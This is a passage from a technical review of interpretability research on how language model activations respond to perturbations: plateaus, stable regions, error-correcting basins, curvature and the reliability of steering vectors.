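The simplest case is a network whose only non-linear operation is the ReLU function. Each neuron outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs (on) or zero (off). As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear map plus a constant. The places where neurons switch divide the input space into flat-sided pieces called polytopes. The slope can change from one piece to the next, but the values agree at the border, so the network is continuous and piecewise linear.

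This doesn't prevent sudden changes. The two-neuron network

f(t) = ReLU(1000t) − ReLU(1000t − 1)

outputs 0 when t is negative and 1 when t is above 0.001, with a steep straight line in between. Someone who tested it at intervals of 0.01 would see what looks like a jump.

Most language models use smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU without the corner. Their other operations are smooth too, so the output probabilities are a differentiable function of the activations at any layer. But a differentiable function can be arbitrarily steep. In models that route each token to a few blocks of neurons, the function is not even guaranteed to be differentiable, because a tiny change in the activations can switch the routing.

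A true jump occurs when a model has to pick a token. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible, with scores a and b. The softmax function gives A the probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, A and B, with logits a and b. If a is 2.01 and b is 2.00, A has a probability of 50.25%. If a small change to an activation lowers a to 1.99, the probability falls to 49.75%. A model that samples from these probabilities would choose A almost as often as before, but one that always picks the most likely token would switch from A to B. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the rest of the text may differ completely.

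The probabilities can also change steeply. Let a − b = kt, where t is the position along a path and the tokens tie at t = 0. Moving from t = −0.1 to t = 0.1 raises A's probability from 40% to 60% if k = 4, but from almost 0% to almost 100% if k = 100.

Networks run on computers are not strictly continuous, because computers round numbers. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B in extremely small steps. Most steps left the final activation exactly unchanged, so the median slope was zero. A few produced small jumps, and dividing these by the much smaller steps gave average slopes in the millions. When the two most likely tokens were almost tied, steps of 10⁻¹⁰ switched the choice about 16% of the time. These effects matter more for reproducing a model's output on different hardware than for interpretability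 experiments, which use far larger changes. For changes of size 0.1, Islam and colleagues found that the response again depended on the direction of the change, as the model's slopes would predict.

### Stable regions

Even at these larger scales, the response is often very uneven. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The researchers called the flat area around an activation a plateau, and found none around points drawn from a normal distribution.

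Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what happens between two real activations. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". If A and B are the activations at that word after the first layer, they replaced A with

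A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation at the last layer moved. For this pair it hardly moved at first, changed sharply somewhere in the middle, and then hardly moved again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly steady.

They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp borders, and that similar prompts share a region. The second conclusion is less secure because they divided each curve by its total change, so a steady curve for "mist" and "dust" doesn't show whether the output changed a little or a lot.

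In 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the change was sharper in larger models, within a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also sharper after more training, and untrained models responded almost steadily, so models learn the borders. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

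These stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces, or polytopes, of a ReLU network. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along a path that crossed only one border between stable regions. A gate is a neuron-like unit that controls how much of another signal passes through. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a sign change only approximates crossing from one polytope to another. Even so, the result suggests that counting polytopes greatly overstates how many different things a network does.

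### How layers build a plateau

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus through the layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the border between them. Holding the outputs of the MLPs fixed at their average along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention heads had little effect. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations.

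Layers that each respond gradually can together produce an abrupt response, as a toy calculation shows. Let t be the position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. This function is smooth, leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and has a slope of only 1.5 at the midpoint. But a point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five. After ten layers, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

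The same activation space can look smooth or step-like depending on how many layers lie between the intervention and the measurement. Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth transitions between weekdays by steering at layer 28 of 32, which left few layers to sharpen the response.

### Error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel ran their experiment because of a prediction about superposition. Interference between features could grow over many layers, so the network would need to suppress small errors while letting real features through.

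Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that a network without superposition should also have plateaus if it behaves correctly and reads information along particular directions. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.04 along any given direction, so random noise barely affects any one reading. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because the same noise had a greater effect when added to an artificial activation.

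Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction. If a network suppresses noise but responds to features, a perturbation along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally large mixture of two. They modelled the effect of a perturbation as depending on

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p,

where v₁ and v₂ are its components along two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p = 2 and the weights are equal, only the perturbation's length matters, by Pythagoras's theorem. If p is larger, mixtures have less effect than pure directions. A value of 2 would also leave the network unable to favour more directions than it has dimensions, which superposition requires.

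The researchers rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and recorded the angle at which the response near the output passed a threshold. They used six kinds of direction for the rotations. One kind came from contrasting prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", one from SAE features, and one from a search for directions with large effects. The other three were controls.

| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
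| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Search for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models, but the effect is small. With p = 2.3, about the median for contrasting prompts, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a change along just one of them to reach the threshold. If the network had a completely separate threshold for each feature, the mixture would have to be 41% larger.

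Imprecise directions could explain part of the gap. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, and 2.3–2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But a high p isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Basins around natural activations

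In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared natural activations with artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew one artificial set from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariances as the natural activations, and made another by shuffling the values of each coordinate separately across the natural activations.

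One experiment measured how fast the output of a few layers changed with the angle around a circle centred on the origin and passing through two activations. When both activations were natural, the output changed slowly near each one, in areas called basins, and quickly in the stretch between them, called a barrier. Pairs of artificial activations usually shared one basin. The natural pair had a higher barrier than the artificial pair 94–99.6% of the time.

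Natural activations generally get longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones shrank in many layers. In each model's best layer, this difference almost completely separated natural activations from normally distributed artificial ones, though in some late layers it was little better than guessing. After passing through more layers, artificial activations began to grow at the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. But growth only measures change in length, so an activation could grow at the natural rate without coming to resemble any natural one.

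The artificial activations may also have been too easy to tell apart from real ones. Real activations cluster by word and topic, while a single normal distribution also puts points in the gaps between clusters. A harder comparison would keep the clusters, for instance by sampling from the mixtures of factor analysers that Shafran and colleagues fitted. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) had tested closer imitations built from SAE features. The plateaus around these were less pronounced than around real activations, even when the imitations matched how often the features were active and how similar their directions were.

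Basins seem useful for steering. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers fell into two different basins. Pushing only the first token's activations into the refusal basin, in an answer to "Why is the sky blue?", made the model refuse, and the later tokens' activations then fell into that basin without further steering.

In a larger test, Finlayson's team steered Llama 3.1 from English into Chinese, setting the strength for each token so that its activation landed at the slowest point of the next basin. On text from a new source, the share of tokens that were clearly not Chinese fell from 8.2% with the best fixed strength to 6.6%, and the share that were Chinese rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. Choosing the best strength for each token with hindsight brought these shares to 3.9% and 82.4%. The basins help in choosing how far to steer, but they leave much of the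 variation unexplained.

### Curvature and unreliable steering

Plateaus describe the response over large distances. A local measure is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Let L(v) be a model's loss with a steering vector v, which is low when the model is likely to produce the desired token. A small change u to the vector gives

L(v + u) ≈ L(v) + g · u + ½ uᵀHu,

where g is the slope and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature is 400 in one direction and 1 in another, the last term for a step of 0.1 is 2 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. An increase of 2 in the loss makes the desired token about seven times less probable.

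*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated these curvatures for four behaviours, such as positive sentiment and honest disagreement, at three layers in each of three models with 7–8 billion parameters. In all 36 cases, the largest estimated curvature was at least 50 times the smallest, and in one case it was 3,727 times. The response is differentiable in every direction, but a linear approximation fails at much smaller changes in some directions than in others.

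The researchers call the 15 directions with the greatest curvature sharp. These directions usually contain only 1–5% of a standard steering vector's squared length. When the researchers steered with only this part of the vector, the undesired token was more probable than the desired one for 53–100% of inputs. However, this measure, as they define it, also counts inputs for which the undesired token was already more probable before steering, and random vectors scored 60–86% in most cases. Their claim that steering with the sharp part reverses the behaviour is therefore too strong.

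Removing the sharp part of the steering vector is a better test, and it improved the generated text in all 25 cases the researchers tried. For sentiment at one layer of Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In a test on Llama, removing a part with 2.6% of the vector's squared length reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions by a factor of three to four. So a steering vector can fail because of a small component that the network responds to erratically, even if most of the vector points the right way. The theory applies only near the steering strength at which the researchers measured the curvature, and they acknowledge that it doesn't formally cover the stronger steering used for some of these results.

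The sharp directions also overlapped with the top principal components of the activations only about as much as two random sets of directions would. A plot of the activations is therefore little help in finding the directions in which the network's response bends most.

Other measures of sensitivity do follow the shape of the activations. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along the activations the layer receives. Training should therefore make a network most responsive in the directions in which its activations vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports results consistent with this. When steered activations were pushed off their path, with their length and the strength of the target concept held fixed, the model's predictions got worse. They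 worsened most when the push was along principal components and least when it was in random directions. These results concern the size of the response, so they don't conflict with those of Azizi and colleagues, who measured how quickly the response's slope changes.

### Categories or a continuous code?

Plateaus have two plausible explanations. The network may sort a continuous space into discrete categories, so that position within a region carries no meaning. Or it may represent a continuous value by position on a curve or surface, and remove noise that pushes activations away from it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention a version of the second as an alternative explanation of their results.

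The sharp borders between unrelated prompts don't show whether the network's code is categorical or continuous. No text lies halfway between "very" and "in", so the network would keep those contexts apart with either kind of code. The basins for English, Chinese and Greek don't distinguish the two either, because languages are already categories. Haiku's character counts are evidence for a continuous code in at least one case. Its line breaks depend on differences of a few characters, so it can't be sorting counts into a handful of coarse groups.

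A representation can also combine smooth variation with steps. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured distances between the average activations for numbers from 4 to 20 in six models. The difference between two numbers' logarithms predicted these distances fairly well. Adding a fixed amount for pairs with one single-digit and one two-digit number improved the prediction in every middle layer, raising the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09. There was no comparable gap between cold and hot temperatures. The improvement was larger between two-digit and three-digit numbers, at 0.16 to 0.48. But the numbers in that test ran from 70 to 130, so their logarithms differed by at most 0.62, while the fixed amount was 1. The prediction there was therefore close to a pure division into two groups. These results measure distances between activations, so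 they don't show whether the network's response to small changes in its activations also has steps.

The two readings imply different responses to small movements along the curve. Suppose a researcher moves an activation along the curve from 3.2 to 3.4. Later layers should preserve the new value if they only remove noise, but map both values to 3 if they sort values into whole numbers. In either case, the effect of an equal step off the curve should fade. Researchers can therefore distinguish the readings by comparing the effects of equal steps along and off the curve at many positions. If the code is continuous, steps along the curve should have the larger effect everywhere. If it is categorical, they should have the larger effect only near the borders between categories, and both effects should be small elsewhere.

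A decision like whether to break a line has to be abrupt even if the count behind it is continuous, so the researcher should measure activations in later layers or an output that can vary gradually. The steps across the curve should follow directions in which real activations differ, because networks are insensitive to most random directions.

None of the plateau studies made this comparison. Finlayson and colleagues leave open what happens between very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, and suggest that these may lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The lists of numbers that Sarfati and colleagues gave to Llama would suit a test of this, because the mean Llama predicts can take many closely spaced values. Sarfati and colleagues steered only at the last layer, where no MLP remains to flatten the response. Repeating their experiment at an early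 layer would show whether the predicted mean still rises steadily or moves in steps.
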